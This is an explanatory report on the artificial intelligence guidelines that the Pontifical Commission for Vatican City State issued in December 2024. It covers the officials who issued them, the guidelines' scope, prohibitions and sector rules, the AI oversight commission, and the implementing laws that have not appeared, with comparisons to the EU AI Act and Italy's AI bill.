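# Vatican City State's guidelines on artificial intelligence and the officials who issued them

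## Who governs Vatican City State and who issued the guidelines

On 16 December 2024 the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, the state's legislature, issued its first rules on artificial intelligence (AI). They took effect on 1 January 2025. Decree No. DCCII (702) has only two articles, and the rules themselves are in its annex, *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). The annex has fifteen articles, which cover general principles, prohibitions and oversight. Cardinal Fernando Vérgez Alzaga signed the decree as President. Sister Raffaella Petrini, who has since succeeded him, was then Secretary General of the Governorate, the body that runs the state from day to day.

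The guidelines apply to the Governorate's offices and staff, to the state's courts, and to the firms and professionals who work for the Governorate under contract. They do not bind the Catholic Church or the Roman Curia, the offices through which the pope governs the Church.

### Vatican City State and the Holy See

The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church under the pope. It has its own standing in international law, conducts diplomacy, and works through the Curia, whose main departments are called dicasteries. Vatican City State is a territory that Italy and the Holy See created by the Lateran Treaty of 1929 so that the pope would not have to govern the Church from another country's soil. It covers about 49 hectares and has roughly 700 citizens, according to The Pillar's *Leo XIV issues new fundamental law*.

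*Legge fondamentale dello Stato della Città del Vaticano*, the constitution or "Fundamental Law" that Leo XIV gave Vatican City State on 31 July 2026, declares the state and its legal order distinct from the Curia and the other institutions of the Holy See. However, the same people often serve both the state and the Holy See. The Governorate of Vatican City State's *May Artificial Intelligence continue to develop* (2024) reports a speech on AI that Petrini gave in Geneva as head of the Holy See's delegation, while she held office in the state's administration.

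Article 1 of the guidelines covers the Governorate inside Vatican territory, plus the Governorate's own activities in properties outside the city-state that fall under Articles 15 and 16 of the Lateran Treaty. On that wording, a dicastery that used a chatbot to draft its letters would fall outside the rules, even if its offices were in Vatican territory. *La inteligencia artificial en el estado de la Ciudad del Vaticano* (Nicolás Sans, Zamora García and Fernández Tamames, 2025), an article in a Spanish canon-law journal, describes the decree more broadly, as applying in Vatican territory and in activities related to the Holy See.

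### The Commission, the Governorate and their officers

The pope holds all legislative, executive and judicial power in the state but leaves others to exercise most of it. The Pontifical Commission, whose members he appoints for five-year terms, legislates except on matters he reserves for himself. The Commission had the same legislative role under the earlier Fundamental Law of 13 May 2023, which was in force when it issued the decree.

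The Governorate is the executive. Its directorates and offices manage security, public health, the post, telecommunications, building works and the Vatican Museums. The President of the Commission automatically becomes President of the Governorate, according to the Governorate's description of the 2023 arrangements. The Secretary General assists the President, carries out the President's directives and keeps the state seal. Under the 2026 law, the Secretary General also stands in when the President is absent, but cannot issue laws or other normative acts in the President's place.

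The President who signed the AI rules on behalf of the Commission also ran the administration that had to follow them, so the usual separation between a legislature and the administration it regulates is missing.

### The decree as a legal act

Vatican law has several kinds of enactment, and the kind used affects how much authority the guidelines have. Under the current Fundamental Law, the Commission approves laws and other normative provisions, and the laws go to the pope for consideration before promulgation. The President, acting alone, can issue decrees that carry out existing rules. In urgent cases, the President can also issue decrees with the force of law, which lapse unless the Commission converts them into law within ninety days.

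The Commission itself issued Decree DCCII. Nicolás Sans and colleagues describe the Governorate's rule-making and emergency powers and then write that the decree came by "this institutional route", which could suggest that the executive acted first and the Commission confirmed the decree afterwards. But the heading and the enacting formula both name the Commission, and the preamble does not cite urgency. The decree does not mention papal approval either. The guidelines are an act of the state's ordinary legislature, not a papal document.

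The guidelines are binding, despite their name. The first article of the decree promulgates the annex as an integral part of the act, and the closing formula orders everyone concerned to observe it and to have it observed. The fourth article of the annex forbids a list of practices outright. Most of the text states general principles, however, and the Commission left the detail to later laws and regulations.

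The preamble cites nine earlier texts. It begins with *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the care of creation, and *Per meglio armonizzare*, an apostolic letter of January 2024. It then cites three texts on how the state works: Title III of the 2023 Fundamental Law, the 2018 law on the state's government, and four articles of the 2008 law on the sources of law. The other four cover subjects that the guidelines also address: cultural heritage (2001), copyright (2017), public contracts (2020) and the protection of personal data (April 2024).

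The reference to Title III is slightly odd, because that title concerns the executive function, while the Commission's power to legislate is in Title II, which the preamble does not cite. The likeliest explanation is that the Commission had the Governorate in mind as the addressee, and the recitals after the citations support this. They describe science and technology as products of God-given human creativity, and state that technical progress can also endanger survival and the common good. They then record that the Governorate had noted the wide use of AI systems and thought general principles necessary to keep its choices ethical.

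The Commission ordered that the sealed original be deposited in the state's archive of laws and the text printed in the supplement to the *Acta Apostolicae Sedis*, the Holy See's official gazette. Copies were also to be posted on the door of the Governorate's offices, in the San Damaso courtyard, in the state's post offices and on the Governorate's website. The Governorate's online announcement is undated, but it refers to 1 January 2025 as a future date, so it must have appeared in the second half of December. In it, the Governorate notes that it had never regulated AI before.

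The guidelines took effect only sixteen days after they were signed. Nicolás Sans and colleagues contrast this with the European Union's AI Act, which applies in stages over several years, and see the speed as evidence that the Vatican can act as a "global moral legislator". That reading is generous, because a handful of appointed legislators writing principles for one small administration can move faster than a union of 27 countries regulating a market, whatever the moral weight of either text.

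### The officials and their statements on AI

Vérgez's part in the decree is clear because his name appears above the title of President. Petrini's is slightly less clear because the copy on the journal platform of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile gives the title of Secretary General without a name. Tridente (2025), in *Vatican also has guidelines on artificial intelligence*, reported that the decree bore both signatures. This is probably right, since Petrini was Secretary General on that date and the decree has a signature line for the Secretary General.

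The Governorate's announcement quotes Pope Francis but neither Vérgez nor Petrini, and it presents the guidelines as a response to Francis's appeal about AI to the G7 leaders in June 2024. Vérgez's only known contribution on AI is signing the decree. Petrini had spoken publicly about AI at least twice in the year of the decree. At a forum in Geneva held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, she called for experts from various fields to develop a regulatory framework for AI.

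Petrini returned to the subject at another ITU meeting, held in New Delhi on 14 October 2024, two months before the decree. The Governorate of Vatican City State's *Vatican Delegation at the ITU Global Standard Symposium (GSS-24)* (2024) gives her full address, in which she answered two set questions. Asked about international cooperation on AI standards, she replied that AI "remains a tool at the service of the human being", and that the criteria and data developers choose for training do much to determine whether a system respects fundamental rights and works reliably. She said cooperation should produce shared policies built on safety standards and ethical principles. Asked for advice to other leaders, she recommended setting priorities by the good of the human person and recalled a proposal by the Holy See for an international agency on the peaceful use of AI.

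Several of these ideas reappear in the guidelines, especially the view of AI as a tool that serves people. But they were also common in the Holy See's statements at the time, and Petrini did not mention that the state was preparing its own rules. His speech suggests what a senior official of the Governorate thought that autumn, but it is weak evidence about who wrote the decree.

Petrini has continued to speak about AI as President. In an editorial for *From the Heart of the State* (2025), the quarterly newsletter of the Governorate of Vatican City State, she wrote that AI "must be managed, not passively endured", and that debate about its use cannot ignore that it is not another human being. The Diocese of Hallam's *Future of work doesn’t lie in machines, but in humanity’s moral decisions* reports that she argued at a conference in Rome on AI and work that people should neither fear the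 technology nor simply accept it.

### Who drafted the text

No official source names an author. The Governorate states that it "developed" the guidelines and describes them as the result of "a shared effort", without saying who took part. Antonino Intersimone, the director of its telecommunications and information systems, wrote of "deep and shared work" in the newsletter a year later. *The Principles behind the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer the Governorate published in January 2025, sets out the values that inspired the drafting but does not name the drafters.

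The normal procedure suggests who may have helped draft the decree. According to the Governorate's description of the 2023 arrangements, the General Councillor and the Councillors of the State, who are legal and policy advisers, helped the Commission and the President draft laws. The 2026 Fundamental Law lists the Councillors, the Governorate's Legal Office and "other experts" as sources of help with draft legislation. Any of these could have worked on the decree, but there is no public statement that the Legal Office or an outside adviser did. Intersimone's directorate may also have contributed. He and his deputy, Luigi Salimbeni, were in the delegation to New Delhi, and he later wrote the newsletter's main article on the guidelines. This shows familiarity with the subject but does not establish that the directorate helped draft the decree.

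Nicolás Sans and colleagues instead trace the decree's doctrinal origin to the Curia, where two dicasteries, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, jointly produced *Antiqua et nova*, the Holy See's long note on AI and human intelligence. They write that the note explicitly inspired the decree. But the dicasteries issued the note on 28 January 2025, six weeks after the decree, and the decree's preamble cites nothing from either of them. The decree's drafters might have seen an early version or drawn on the same papal speeches, but the article offers no evidence of contact between the two groups.

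Article 2 of the guidelines defines an "AI system" in almost the same words as the EU's AI Act, including the references to varying levels of autonomy and "explicit or implicit" objectives. Whoever prepared the text had evidently read the Act or something that copied from it.

### Changes since the decree

Vérgez left office soon afterwards. ANSA's *Pope appoints Sister Petrini president of Governorate* (2025) reported that Francis had named Petrini President of both the Commission and the Governorate from 1 March 2025. She chose the members of the AI oversight body in this capacity, according to the Governorate of Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

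Her promotion raised a legal difficulty, because the 2023 Fundamental Law required the President to be a cardinal and Petrini was not one. Catholic World Report's *Pope Leo XIV issues new constitution for Vatican City State* (2026) describes the appointment as legally irregular until the law was changed. Ballivor Kildalkey's *Pope issues new constitution for Vatican City State* (2026), an Irish parish's repost of an EWTN News report, adds that the Vatican later said Francis had modified the Fundamental Law in connection with the appointment. If he did, the appointment had a legal basis from the start, and the later reforms only wrote it into the text. The Pillar and Catholic World Report also state, mistakenly, that only cardinals could be members of the Commission. Article 8 of the 2023 law already allowed "other members" and reserved only the presidency for cardinals.

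On 19 November 2025, Leo XIV (2025) rewrote the first paragraph of Article 8 so that the President may come from among the other members as well as from the cardinals. He made the change in *The Composition and Presidency of the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State*, a *motu proprio*, which is an edict that a pope issues on his own initiative. He said he wished to consolidate solutions already in use.

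The Fundamental Law of 31 July 2026 replaced the 2023 law entirely and kept the new rule. The *Nota esplicativa*, the Holy See Press Office's official note on the law, adds that the law clarifies the duties of the President and the Secretary General and how they work together. A new Article 16 makes the President responsible for directing the administration and allows some executive functions to be delegated to the Secretary General. On the day the law appeared, The Pillar named Petrini as President and Archbishop Emilio Nappa and the lawyer Giuseppe Puglisi-Alibrandi as the two Secretaries General under her. It also quoted Vatican News, the Holy See's news service, as interpreting the new law to permit more than one Secretary General. The law itself uses the singular, as does the article of the guidelines that makes the Secretary General chair of the AI oversight body.

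None of this altered the guidelines, because the 2026 law repeals earlier rules only where they conflict with it, and the guidelines do not regulate how the state fills its highest offices. An amendment to the guidelines would go to the same Commission, where Petrini now presides. If she were absent, the longest-serving cardinal among the members would preside.

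## What the guidelines require and forbid

The guidelines have three chapters. Articles 1 to 4 contain the scope, the definitions, the general duties and the prohibitions. Articles 5 to 13 apply these to particular kinds of work, from health care to the courts, and the last two articles deal with oversight and later legislation. Much of the wording comes from an AI bill that the Italian government had sent to the Senate seven months earlier, though the Vatican's drafters added to it and left parts out.

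### Who must follow them

Article 1 applies the guidelines to five groups: the Governorate's operational bodies, its scientific bodies, the state's courts, the Governorate's staff, and the outside firms and professionals who deal with it under the rules on public contracts. The last group includes bidders, so the guidelines could apply to a company before it has won any work.

The most important omission from the guidelines' scope is the Roman Curia. The Church's own tribunals, such as the Roman Rota, which hears marriage cases, are also outside the scope because Article 1 names only the state's courts. The guidelines also do not cover pilgrims and museum visitors who use AI on their own phones.

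The guidelines' scope is less clear when the Governorate works for the Curia. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State notes in the preamble that the Governorate also does work for the Holy See, and Article 1 does not exempt this work. If the Governorate's telecommunications directorate ran an AI system for a dicastery, the directorate would have to follow the guidelines but the dicastery would not.

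### Definitions and general duties

Article 2 defines an AI system as an automated system that works with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. Such a system infers from the data it receives how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition covers both chatbots and cameras that recognise faces.

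The drafters probably took this wording, which matches the EU's AI Act, from Italian Senate bill 1146. The Senate's print of the bill, *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025), shows the government's text of May 2024 beside the version that Senate committees proposed in March 2025. The parliamentary research services noted in *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2024) that the bill defined an AI system exactly as the Act does but defined an AI model differently. The bill described models as identifying "recurring structures" in "collections of data", phrases that appear in the guidelines but not in the Act's definition.

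Other passages are even closer to the Italian bill. The clause in Article 10 making a human being solely responsible for administrative decisions shares 25 consecutive words with the bill's Article 13, and Article 12, on the courts, differs from the bill's Article 14 by only a few words. The Italian government introduced the bill on 20 May 2024, before the Vatican issued its guidelines, so it cannot have copied them.

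The Vatican did not have to follow Italy. According to Nicolás Sans and colleagues, the state stopped adopting Italian laws automatically in 2008 and now assesses them case by case. They also call the decree unique legislation with a theological foundation. That description fits the passages on Creation and the pope's mission, but much of the working text is secular Italian drafting.

Article 2 defines risk as a use of data in an AI system that exposes someone or something to a high probability of harm. This definition leaves out the severity of the harm, so a small chance of a disaster would not count. The EU's AI Act defines risk by both probability and severity. However, hardly any rule in the guidelines depends on Article 2's definition.

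Under Article 3, everyone covered by the guidelines must respect human dignity and the common good when they test, develop, adopt or use AI. They must also monitor how they process data, so that the results are correct, reliable and appropriate. Systems must protect the state's security and personal data, avoid discrimination, and respect economic sustainability and the care of Creation. The Governorate's bodies and the courts must also preserve human decision-making power and make sure that AI does not harm the pope's pastoral mission, the integrity of the Catholic Church or the Governorate's institutional work.

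The Italian bill protects democratic political life at the same point in its list of principles. It also lists gender equality and explainability, which the Vatican guidelines omit. Without an explainability principle, people affected by an AI-assisted decision have no stated right to learn how the system produced its result.

### The seven prohibitions

Article 4 forbids the use of an AI system that:

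- (a) draws general "anthropological" conclusions with discriminatory effects on people;
- (b) uses subliminal manipulation that could cause physical or psychological harm to a person or group;
- (c) prevents people with disabilities from accessing AI and its functions;
- (d) creates social inequalities through data processing, degrading human dignity and violating fundamental human principles;
- (e) could compromise public order and the security of the state and the Lateran Treaty areas, and encourage crime;
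- (f) has purposes that conflict with the pope's mission, the integrity of the Church or the Governorate's institutional work;
- (g) conflicts with the guidelines themselves.

Santoro (2025), in *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, presents the prohibitions as putting the principles of Article 3 into effect. This is clearest in (f), which turns the duty to protect the pope's mission into a ban. Prohibition (g) has the widest reach because it forbids any breach of the guidelines. The list that bans subliminal manipulation therefore also bans a poster without the required AI label.

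The guidelines do not set penalties for violations or establish a complaints procedure. A violation might still count as misconduct under the staff regulations or as a breach of contract, but the guidelines do not specify this. The Italian bill, by contrast, proposed a new criminal offence of unlawfully spreading content generated or manipulated with AI.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits eight practices. Both the Act and the Vatican guidelines ban harmful subliminal manipulation. The guidelines' prohibition (d) partly overlaps with the Act's ban on social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and treating them worse as a result. The guidelines' prohibition (a) might cover some of the biometric categorisation that the Act forbids, such as inferring a person's race or political opinions from their face.

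The guidelines have no specific counterpart to several of the Act's bans, including those on predicting crimes solely from personality profiles, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images, and inferring employees' emotions at work. The Act also restricts police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The guidelines have no similar rule, which matters because the state has to protect large crowds of visitors.

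Nothing in Article 5 of the Act corresponds to (c), (e), (f) or (g). The drafters seem to have adapted (c) from the Italian bill, which guarantees people with disabilities full access to AI systems "and their functions". This is severe as a prohibition, because an office could not lawfully use a tool that was inaccessible to a blind colleague.

Nicolás Sans and colleagues contrast the Vatican's ban on anything contrary to its spiritual mission with the EU's willingness to allow some exceptions. The Vatican's prohibitions are broader but harder to apply. For example, an official could not tell from (d) whether software that ranks job applicants "creates social inequalities".

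The guidelines' definition of an AI system comes from the EU's AI Act, although probably through Italy. The guidelines do not draw on the Act's risk-based approach, although Interaksyon's *A look at Vatican City's new artificial intelligence law* reported that they do. The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and sets heavier obligations for the more dangerous ones. The guidelines are organised by subject and department, and their general duties are the same for a translation tool as for a system that helps to diagnose cancer.

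### Rules for particular kinds of work

The articles on health, museums and infrastructure each permit a particular directorate to use AI under set conditions. The articles on administration and employment do the same for the Governorate more generally. The most common condition is that the system must not limit the judgement of the person in charge.

Article 5, on information and data, applies to every sector. Anyone who processes personal data with AI must follow the state's data protection regulation of April 2024. AI must not compromise freedom of expression or the truthfulness, impartiality or completeness of information. Nobody may use it with the aim of discriminating, violating human dignity or damaging the image of the state or the Church. Because this last rule concerns aims, an accurate analysis that happened to embarrass the Governorate should be permissible.

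Article 5 also requires clear and simple language about the use of AI, so that people can object to "incorrect" processing of their data. This again follows the Italian bill almost word for word. On 20 November 2024, less than four weeks before the decree, the Italian Senate's Justice Committee criticised that right to object as too limited. The law that resulted from the bill, Parlamento italiano's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), instead gives people the right to object even to authorised processing and to know the risks involved. The Vatican's text still has the narrower wording. It extends the same rules to biometric data, such as facial images and fingerprints, but only "as far as compatible", and does not explain when they would be incompatible.

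The Directorate of Health and Hygiene may introduce AI to improve treatment and public health. It must inform everyone who uses its services about the AI systems it applies, and staff must check and update those systems periodically. The systems must not restrict doctors' judgement.

The articles on museums and infrastructure have no equivalent in the Italian bill. The Vatican Museums may use AI to conserve, manage and display their collections, as long as this does not endanger the objects. Restorers who use it must follow internationally recognised methods and the technical direction of the Museums. The Directorate of Infrastructure and Services may use AI to make building works and services more economically and environmentally sustainable. It must handle technical data without compromising security.

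In employment, Article 11 allows AI for staff training and for workplace health and safety. It also allows AI in recruitment if the process is transparent and prevents discrimination between candidates. Managers keep their power to decide. Unlike Article 11, the Italian bill required employers to tell workers about AI in the cases that existing law specified, and it named the forbidden grounds of discrimination, including sex, age, ethnic origin and religious belief.

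The guidelines are least detailed on security. Article 13 leaves the principles for AI in security and cybersecurity to a separate regulation. In the meantime, the general duties and prohibitions still apply, because Articles 3 and 4 make no exception for security. But they leave practical questions open, such as whether the state's security service may run facial recognition on its cameras. Italy's bill instead exempted national security bodies from most of its rules but still required them to respect constitutional rights.

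### The "IA" label and the ownership of AI-made content

Article 7 requires content made with AI to carry the letters "IA", for *intelligenza artificiale*. The rule covers text, music, photographs, audiovisual and radio material, and the figurative arts. It is one of the firmest in the guidelines because it leaves offices no room for partial compliance.

The article does not specify where the label goes or how much AI assistance makes it necessary. Read literally, the article covers AI used in "reproduction" and "extraction" as well as creation, so a museum catalogue that staff had scanned and transcribed with AI would need the label. It is unclear whether a letter that an official wrote and then corrected with a chatbot would need it too.

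The article also makes the Governorate the exclusive owner of content that anyone creates with AI in the city-state or the Lateran Treaty areas. Its rights include economic use of the content and *paternità*, the right to be recognized as the author. The rule has no exception for private individuals or the Curia. Read literally, it would give the Governorate ownership of a picture a tourist generated on a phone in the Vatican Museums and a speech a dicastery drafted with a chatbot.

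This is hard to reconcile with Article 1, which limits all later provisions to the Governorate and the groups listed in that article. In the Lateran Treaty areas, Article 1 covers only the Governorate's own activities. The better interpretation is that Article 1 limits Article 7, so that the Governorate owns only what its own bodies, staff and contractors make with AI. A legislator who wanted to take property from visitors and from the Holy See's own departments would surely have said so explicitly. But the Governorate repeated the broad version in its January 2025 explainer, which describes its rights as extending to content created "within its territory".

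The narrower interpretation still leaves a problem for contractors. Under Article 7, a design firm would lose its rights in an AI-made image if it produced the image inside the Vatican, but not if it did so in its studio in Rome. With an online model, the user and server may be in different countries, and the article does not specify which location counts as the place of creation.

### Administrative decisions

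Article 10 allows officials to use AI to simplify and shorten procedures and to improve the administration's performance, but only to support their work. The person who uses it keeps the power to decide and remains "solely responsible" for the measures and procedures involved.

The article also requires two reports. One must analyse the impact "of the regulation" before the administration develops or applies an AI system. The other must evaluate the effects on the Vatican's legal order six months after the "regulatory intervention" takes effect. This language suits a new law better than new software, and it leaves some doubt about when the six months begin if an office simply installs a tool. The natural solution is to count from the day the office starts using the tool. The article does not specify who must write or receive the reports, or require their publication.

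If a Governorate office wanted a language model to sort parking permit applications by type and urgency and flag incomplete ones, Article 1 would cover the office, its staff and the supplier. The model would be an AI system under Article 2 because it generates recommendations from the data it receives. The AI oversight commission would give an opinion on the proposal, and the office would have to prepare the impact report before going ahead.

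The office would then have to check the design against the prohibitions. If the model gave lower priority to applicants with foreign names, the office would probably breach (a) and (d). The office would also need to comply with the data protection regulation, tell applicants in plain language that it uses AI, and let them object to incorrect processing. Article 3 requires it to verify that the sorting is correct, but not to keep a record of its checks. Any letter the model wrote to an applicant would need the "IA" label. After six months the office would need the second report.

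An official would still have to grant or refuse each permit and would be solely responsible for the outcome. This clearly covers a refusal, but it is less clear how it applies if the model ranks an application last and nobody opens it for two months, because no one has then made a decision. The Italian bill would have helped here because it required public bodies to tell people how the AI worked and to make its use traceable. The corresponding sentence in Article 10 also aims to shorten procedures, but it only requires the administration to make "regulatory interventions" known. If the permits concerned security, the office would also have to wait for the rules promised in Article 13.

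### The courts

Article 12 allows the state's courts to use AI only to organise and simplify judicial work and to research case law and legal scholarship. Only a magistrate may interpret the law, assess facts and evidence, or adopt any measure. A Vatican court could therefore use AI to schedule hearings or find precedents, but not to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, even if the judge were free to ignore the estimate. It is less clear whether a court could use AI to draft a judgment, because it could argue that the software "simplifies" its work.

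Both rules come from the Italian government's original bill. The Vatican's drafters changed "are used" to "can be used" and replaced "always" with "exclusively" in the sentence that reserves decisions to magistrates. They also dropped the clause that put Italy's justice ministry in charge of how the ordinary courts use AI.

Italy then dropped the stricter half of the formula, the closed list of permitted uses. The Senate committees' text of March 2025 kept only the rule reserving decisions to magistrates, and extended it to cover applying the law as well as interpreting it. According to the Senato della Repubblica, the Justice Committee asked on 19 March to restore the original wording, so that courts could use AI only for supporting tasks. The request failed, and Article 15 of Law 132, in force since 10 October 2025, reserves every such decision to the magistrate but does not restrict AI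 to organisation and research.

The EU is also more permissive than the Vatican on this point. *Giustizia e intelligenza artificiale tra l’AI ACT e il disegno di legge*, an Italian legal article, explains that the AI Act classes systems that assist judicial work as high-risk. This means courts may use those that meet the Act's safeguards. An Italian judge may therefore be able to use an AI tool that helps analyse evidence, while a Vatican judge would have to show that the same tool only organised or simplified the work.

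## The commission that oversees the guidelines and the laws meant to follow

The guidelines end with two articles on how the state should put them into practice. Article 14 creates an oversight body, the Governorate's AI Commission, and Article 15 sets a twelve-month deadline for the laws and regulations that would apply the general principles. Petrini appointed the commission's members, probably within three months of the guidelines taking effect. The Governorate's general list of legislation still included no implementing laws in September 2026.

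The AI Commission belongs to Vatican City State. The Holy See Press Office's *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026) records that Leo XIV approved a separate body for the Holy See, the Interdicasterial Commission on AI.

### Members and chair

Under Article 14, the President of the Governorate appoints the AI Commission by her own act. The Secretary General presides over it. Two of the commission's five members must be officials of the Legal Office, two must come from the Directorate of Telecommunications and Information Systems, and one must come from the Directorate of Security Services and Civil Protection. They serve for three years, after which the President may reappoint or replace them.

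The five officials already fill the five seats, so the Secretary General's position is unclear. The Secretary General is probably a sixth person, because the President chooses the members for three years, whereas the pope appoints the Secretary General for five. If the Secretary General has a vote as chair, the six could split evenly, and Article 14 has no rules on voting or quorum.

The Governorate also has two Secretaries General. Petrini held the office alone when the Pontifical Commission issued the decree, but Agenzia Fides' *Appointment of secretaries-general of the Governorate of Vatican City State* (2025) reported that Francis had appointed two successors from 1 March 2025. According to ACI Africa's *Pope Francis Appoints Two Secretaries General in Pontifical Commission*, Francis also allowed Petrini to give each of them specific powers or tasks. She could have assigned the AI Commission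 to one of them, but the Governorate's notices about the commission do not name its chair.

The AI Commission's membership covers law, computing and security. The health directorate, the Vatican Museums and the courts have no seat, although each has its own article in the guidelines. A proposal from the health directorate for software to help diagnose patients could go to a panel with no doctors. The commission may be free to consult one, but Article 14 does not require it to.

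### The four tasks

The AI Commission's first task is to draft the laws and regulations promised in Article 15. It cannot enact them, because that power belongs to the Pontifical Commission. Some gaps can be filled without a full law. The Fundamental Law that Leo XIV issued in 2026 also lets the Pontifical Commission issue general regulations, and Petrini could probably settle some practical details by decree, such as where the "IA" label should go.

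The second task is to give opinions on proposals to test or apply AI systems in the city-state and the Lateran Treaty areas. Article 14 does not require a favourable opinion before a proposal goes ahead, set a deadline for the opinion, or expressly oblige offices to submit their proposals. A duty to submit them seems to follow from the task, since the AI Commission cannot give an opinion on a proposal it never receives. But an office that installed a translation tool without asking could argue that it had broken no rule.

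The AI Commission's third task is to monitor how offices apply AI and report potential risks "for the Governorate" to the governing bodies. This wording in Article 14 mainly covers risks to the institution, although a biased recruitment tool would first harm the rejected applicant. The AI Commission could still report such a case, since unfair hiring would also expose the Governorate to complaints.

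Monitoring also depends on knowing which systems staff use. The Governorate of Vatican City State warned in its newsletter about "shadow AI", meaning systems that employees use at work without authorisation or control. Article 14 gives the AI Commission no express power to inspect computers, demand documents or question staff, so the commission may have to rely on what the directorates choose to disclose.

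The AI Commission must write a report every six months on the impact of AI in the city-state and the Lateran Treaty areas. These reports are broader than the impact reports under Article 10, which concern AI in administrative procedures. Article 14 does not name a recipient or require publication.

### Independence

The chair and every member of the AI Commission work for the administration it oversees. The chair is the Secretary General, a post for which the President proposes a candidate to the pope under the 2026 Fundamental Law. The President also decides whether members serve another term. Article 14 does not protect members from removal during their term, and it has no rule on conflicts of interest.

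A conflict could easily arise over the Governorate's plans for its own AI. In the newsletter, the Governorate said it intended to "evaluate and adopt" systems that would run on its own hardware, so that foreign companies would not handle sensitive state data. In the same issue, Domenico Vetere, the deputy chief of the Governorate's Internet Provider Service, argued that institutions should invest in customised language models and train them further on their own documents. He considered it an unacceptable risk for a body like the Governorate to feed confidential material into public models.

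Vetere's concern about confidentiality is reasonable. But if his service proposed such a model, Davide Giordano, who also works there, would help assess it for the AI Commission, and Article 14 would not require him to step aside. Giordano may already have supported the idea in print, since the article on the Governorate's plans carries the initials "D. G."

The security seat raises a similar problem, because the directorate that would run any facial recognition cameras has a member on the body that drafts the rules for them. Consulting people who know the equipment makes sense, but no member has the specific job of representing the people the cameras would record.

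The commission's opinions are not binding, which is an advantage for the state's courts. Article 1 applies the guidelines to them, so the commission, a panel of executive officials, can comment on a judge's research software. If its opinions were binding, the administration would have some control over how judges work.

A state this small has few AI specialists to choose from, and insiders will understand its systems better than visiting experts would. The Governorate's newsletter describes its commissions as bodies that support the state's governing organs. By that description, the AI Commission is closer to an internal advisory committee than to a regulator, and it would be unfair to expect it to act as a regulator. However, the guidelines create no outside body to check its work. Publishing the six-monthly reports would have been an easy way to let outsiders do some of that checking.

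### The appointments and the members' public statements

The Governorate of Vatican City State's notice announcing the appointments is undated and does not name the five members. It describes Petrini as President, so she must have made the appointments on or after 1 March 2025. Search results first list the notice on 21 March. She therefore most likely made the appointments in March 2025, although the evidence is not conclusive. If so, the first term will end in March 2028.

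The Governorate's newsletter has since named two members of the AI Commission, Giordano and Andrea Tripoli. Other notices place Giordano in the telecommunications directorate, but the newsletter does not give Tripoli's department. The Governorate's published notices and newsletter articles about the commission do not identify the other three members.

Giordano gave the fullest public explanation of the guidelines on 8 September 2025, at a conference organised by the Pontifical Filipino College. The Governorate of Vatican City State's *Conference on “AI & Faith Dialogues”* summarises his speech. He called the guidelines a concrete and operational choice and grouped their contents under four principles: human dignity, the common good, transparency and responsibility. He argued that machines should not make final decisions about life, health or freedom, and that people cannot transfer their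 responsibility to an algorithm. He also said that fingerprints and facial scans need urgent protection because people cannot replace them as they can a password.

Giordano went further than the guidelines in two places. He said that technologies must be explainable, which the guidelines do not require. He also said that no algorithm should write court rulings, a point that Article 12 leaves in some doubt. His answer is sensible and may indicate what the AI Commission would advise, but it does not settle the matter, because the Fundamental Law reserves the authentic interpretation of laws to the Pontifical Commission.

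In a newsletter article on the dangers of AI, Tripoli also defended a right that the guidelines omit. He wrote that people have a fundamental right to know why others make decisions that directly affect them, and to challenge possible errors. His example was a bank that refuses a loan but cannot explain how its software reached the decision. He also called for rigorous checks before anyone introduces AI in justice, health care or finance. Two known members of the AI Commission publicly favour explanations, so one might expect it to propose such a right in its draft laws.

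Giordano's newsletter article, a beginner's guide to AI, was already partly out of date. He wrote that all existing AI is "narrow", meaning that each program is very good at one specific task, but chatbots do not fit that description. A few pages later, Vetere called OpenAI's GPT-5 extremely versatile and listed uses from writing text to solving complex problems. This versatility matters for oversight because an office may get permission to use a general model for translation and then start using it to rank job applicants.

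On 15 and 16 January 2026 Giordano attended a conference on AI and medical education at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Governorate of Vatican City State's *Vatican Participation in “AI as Catalyst”* reports that participants discussed how to train health workers in skills such as listening, empathy and managing uncertainty, and spent the second day turning the discussion into practical guidance for their own institutions. The account identifies Giordano as a member of the AI Commission but mentions no speech or proposal by him and no plan to apply the results in the Vatican's health service. The trip is therefore evidence of his professional contacts more than of the AI Commission's work.

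### The implementing laws

Article 15 provides that the state "will adopt" implementing laws and regulations within twelve months of the decree's entry into force. The state therefore had until the start of January 2026 to adopt them, not just draft them. When the guidelines came out, Glatz reported in *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place* that new laws and regulations would follow.

No implementing law has been found. In September 2026, the guidelines were the only AI text on the Governorate of Vatican City State's list of its most recent general legislation. The newer entries concern public contracts, administrative fees and the Fundamental Law. The Governorate's April 2026 list of criminal and administrative legislation included neither an AI law nor the security regulation promised in Article 13.

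The state may still have adopted rules on AI. The Governorate divides its legislation among several lists, which may be incomplete or out of date, and it might have reasons to keep a regulation on security systems confidential. But a general AI law should be easy to find, because the staff and contractors it binds would need to read it.

The six-monthly reports are not public either. The AI Commission should have completed three by December 2026, whether the count starts in January 2025 or with the appointments in March. In September 2026, the Governorate of Vatican City State's online index of AI news covered the appointments, conferences and seminars but included no report from the AI Commission. Article 14 does not require publication, so the AI Commission may have written every report on time and sent them to Petrini.

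The best evidence that the AI Commission has done any work is a short newsletter article in which the Governorate of Vatican City State said the commission "has already convened" and was taking its first operational steps. The article does not describe a meeting, an opinion or a draft law. It carries the initials "D. G.", so a member of the commission may have written it. It also misdates the decree to 30 December 2024.

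The issue is dated July to September 2025 but quotes a papal speech of 5 December, so it came out less than four weeks before the deadline, or after it. It praises the AI Commission's promptness and lists drafting laws among its tasks, but does not mention that any were ready.

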